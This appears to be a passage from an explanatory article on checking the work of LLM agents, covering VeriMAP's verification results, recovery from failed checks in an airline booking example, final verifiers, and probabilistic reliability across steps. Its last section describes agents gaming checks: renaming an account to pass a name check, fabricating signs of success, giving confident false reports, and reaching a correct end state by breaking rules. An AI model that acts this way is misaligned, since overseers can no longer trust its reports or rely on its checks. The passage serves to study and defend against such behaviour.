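For summaries and other free text, the planner writes a criterion in ordinary language, and another model judges the result against it. A subtask passes only if it meets every check. If it fails, the model that carried it out gets the error and tries again, up to three attempts in all. If all three fail, the planner writes a new plan and VeriMAP starts over, for at most five rounds.

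Xu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the planner and the smaller GPT-4o mini for the subtasks. They compared VeriMAP with a similar system in which a model judged each result without specific checks. The last two columns give the share of all tasks in which VeriMAP's checks were wrong:

| Tasks | General judge, correct | VeriMAP, correct | Wrong result passed | Right result rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
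| MultiHopRAG, questions about news | 77.6% | 78.2% | 21.2% | 4.8% |
| HumanEval, short programs | 89.0% | 93.9% | 2.1% | 18.6% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, longer programs | 28.4% | 40.5% | 23.0% | 21.6% |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 87.0% | 93.6% | 6.4% | 0.4% |
| Olympiads, competition maths | 29.0% | 41.2% | 55.4% | 1.0% |

Specific checks helped most on the hard tasks. In one Olympiad problem, the agent had to find a value of $x$ that never solves an equation, whatever the value of a second unknown. It answered 2 and −2, although −2 always solves the equation. The general judge accepted this answer, but one of VeriMAP's assertions exposed the error and the agent corrected it.

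Even so, VeriMAP's checks passed nearly every wrong answer that remained in the Olympiad tasks. This follows partly from the design, because retrying until the checks pass leaves the mistakes they can't detect. A single GPT-4.1 agent also scored 40.8% on these problems, so VeriMAP's advantage over a strong model working alone was negligible. The advantage was about ten points with the stronger o3 as planner.

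### After a failed check

VeriMAP can safely start again because its tasks are questions and programs in an isolated environment. An agent that changes real bookings has to choose its response more carefully:

| Response | When it fits | Airline example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | repeating the call does no harm | read RES123 again after a timeout | the agent repeats a refund that had gone through |
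| Replan | an assumption of the plan was false | a flight has flown, so explain the refusal | the new plan repeats steps that the agent has already taken |
| Undo | a reliable reverse action exists | restore the passenger's old seat | another passenger has taken the seat |
| Stop | the state is unclear or the next step is irreversible | pass the case to a person | the booking stays cancelled without a refund |

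Any postcondition check, including ToolGate's, runs after the tool has acted, so it can't reverse a payment. If `Refund-Resv` refunds $600 for a $300 ticket, the customer already has the money when the check fails. The airline also can't remove a sent email from another company's server or make the recipient forget it. A database can roll back its own changes only until it commits them.

In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a partial remedy for long transactions. Each step gets a compensating step, which the system runs if a later step fails. For the overpaid refund, this would be a request for the extra $300. But a compensating step can also fail, and the customer may refuse to pay.

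It is often better to delay the irreversible part. The harness can hold outgoing emails in a queue until the other steps have passed their checks. It can also prepare a payment and compare the amount with the booking before sending it, so the airline can still prevent the loss if the amount is wrong.

### Releasing or withholding a finished run

After the last step, the harness has to decide whether to accept the agent's work. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (Zhang, Xu and Chen, 2026) uses $\tau^2$-bench to compare the benefit of this final check with the benefit of a plan.

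To separate the effect of a plan's content from that of a longer prompt, the researchers gave agents either handwritten guidance for the task or the same number of shuffled words from the store's policy. Over 265 matched pairs of retail runs, the real plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The gain was 13 points on the more complex tasks and 2 points on the simpler ones. However, the interval includes zero if either of two particular models is left out, and nobody recorded how much the plans' author knew about the expected solutions.

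The final verifier was the same model that had done the task. It read at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the store's database. It rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs (61%) and withheld 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Verification cost less than a cent per run.

Suppose an agent produces 100 runs, of which 40 are invalid. At these rates, the outcome would be:

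| | Correct runs | Invalid runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Withheld | 10 | 24 | 34 |

The verifier reduces the share of released runs that are wrong from 40% to about 24% (16 of 66). The 24 invalid runs it catches may still have cancelled bookings or paid refunds, because the verifier acts after the agent has finished. The airline can then check the rejected runs for damage.

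Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues calculate the value of an addition to the harness as

$$\text{value} = V\,\Delta P + L\,\Delta F - \Delta C,$$

where $\Delta P$ is the gain in success, $\Delta F$ the reduction in wrong releases and $\Delta C$ the added running cost, while $V$ and $L$ are the values of a success and of an avoided error. The formula counts a correct run as a success even if the verifier withholds it, so it leaves out the cost of reviewing that run. In the example, the verifier prevents 24 wrong releases and holds up 10 correct runs. It therefore pays if a wrong release costs more than about 0.4 times as much as a needless review. In a small airline pilot, the verifier withheld 7 of 17 correct runs. At that rate it would hold up about 25 correct runs to catch 24 invalid ones.

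### Multiplying probabilities across steps

An airline might also want to state how often a whole run will satisfy its conditions. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes probabilistic contracts for this. If a layer's assumption holds, the layer delivers its guarantee with a stated probability, and that guarantee is the next layer's assumption.

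Their example is a care robot that has to visit three rooms. The first layer checks the plan against the instructions and the home's policies. The second checks the surroundings and blocks a visit to Room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The third controls the robot's movements. With guarantees $G_1$, $G_2$ and $G_3$, the chance that all three hold is

$$P(G_1 \land G_2 \land G_3) = P(G_1)\,P(G_2 \mid G_1)\,P(G_3 \mid G_1 \land G_2).$$

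This is always true, but the second factor is the rate at which $G_2$ holds in runs where $G_1$ held. Somebody who measured each layer separately, and multiplied the results, would be assuming that the layers succeed or fail independently. Without that assumption, the separate rates $p_1, \ldots, p_m$ guarantee only

$$P(\text{all hold}) \ge p_1 + \cdots + p_m - (m-1),$$

or zero if the right-hand side is negative. For 20 steps at 98% each, this gives the 60% minimum from the earlier calculation about long runs. The gap between the product and this minimum tends to widen as steps are added or become less reliable:

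| Steps | Rate per step | If independent | Guaranteed without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99% | 97% | 97% |
| 10 | 95% | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 36% | 0% |

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested whether two agents fail independently, using 18,000 missions. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the missions in which either failed. Their failures were less correlated when the second agent ran on a different model.

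When two agents tend to fail on the same missions, multiplying their success rates underestimates how often a chain that needs both will succeed. Assuming independent failures also greatly overestimates how well one agent can catch the other's mistakes as a reviewer. Suppose each agent fails in 10% of missions. If their failures were independent, both would fail in 1% of missions. With the measured overlap, both would fail in about 9.5%, so the reviewer would add almost nothing. The final verifier in Zhang and colleagues' study also used the same model as the agent, but it still caught most invalid runs.

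Recovery changes the calculation. Bhardwaj considers 100 steps that each comply with probability $q = 0.99$. The chance of a run without violations is $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. If the agent repairs a violation with probability $r = 0.95$, the chance that no violation goes unrepaired is at least

$$1 - 100\,(1-q)(1-r) = 95\%.$$

This bound adds up the chances of failure, so it holds even if the steps aren't independent. But it counts a repaired violation as acceptable, which is reasonable for a curt message but wrong for a payment to a stranger.

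All these rates come from past runs, so they may no longer hold after an update to the model or a tool, or when customers start asking for different things. Bensalem and colleagues list this drift as an open problem, along with estimating the rates from runs that influence one another.

### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can satisfy a check without doing what the check was meant to confirm. The office agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" could have passed a check that an account with that name had joined the chat. Retrying makes this more likely, because an agent that keeps trying until a check passes may find a wrong answer that passes before it finds the right one.

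*VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers, which are programs that language models write to decide whether an agent has completed a task. It includes 798 attacks, which exploit something the checker doesn't test, fabricate a sign of success or interfere with the check. The attacks show how an agent could cheat, but not how often agents do so in ordinary work. The checkers also rejected correct results. For all 19 models in the main comparison, the checkers accepted correct results less reliably than they rejected wrong ones. On one booking cancellation, a checker rejected all seven correct runs because it also required a particular text format unrelated to the booking.

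The usual defence is to read the result from a source the agent doesn't control. The verifier in Zhang and colleagues' study read only the conversation, so it could accept a confident false report. The benchmark's scoring uses the final database, which such a report doesn't change. CGAP's completion verifier falls between the two because it reads the tool's reply, which may be wrong. For RES123, the airline could use a separate read-only account to confirm that the booking is cancelled, that the bank has paid the right amount to the right card, and that no other booking has changed.

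The airline should test this check too. *Veritas* (2026) tries verifiers on final states in which the agent did nothing, stopped halfway or left one corrupted file. It also deletes one condition at a time from a verifier and looks for a test case that exposes the gap. The airline could try its check on a booking that was cancelled but not refunded, and on one that was refunded to the wrong card.

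An agent can also reach the right final state after breaking the rules along the way. Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 research on this problem, where it is called corrupt success. For example, the upgrade to business class ends with the same cancelled booking and refund as a proper cancellation, so the checker also needs a log of every call. The harness has to write that log, because a log written by the agent would itself need checking.
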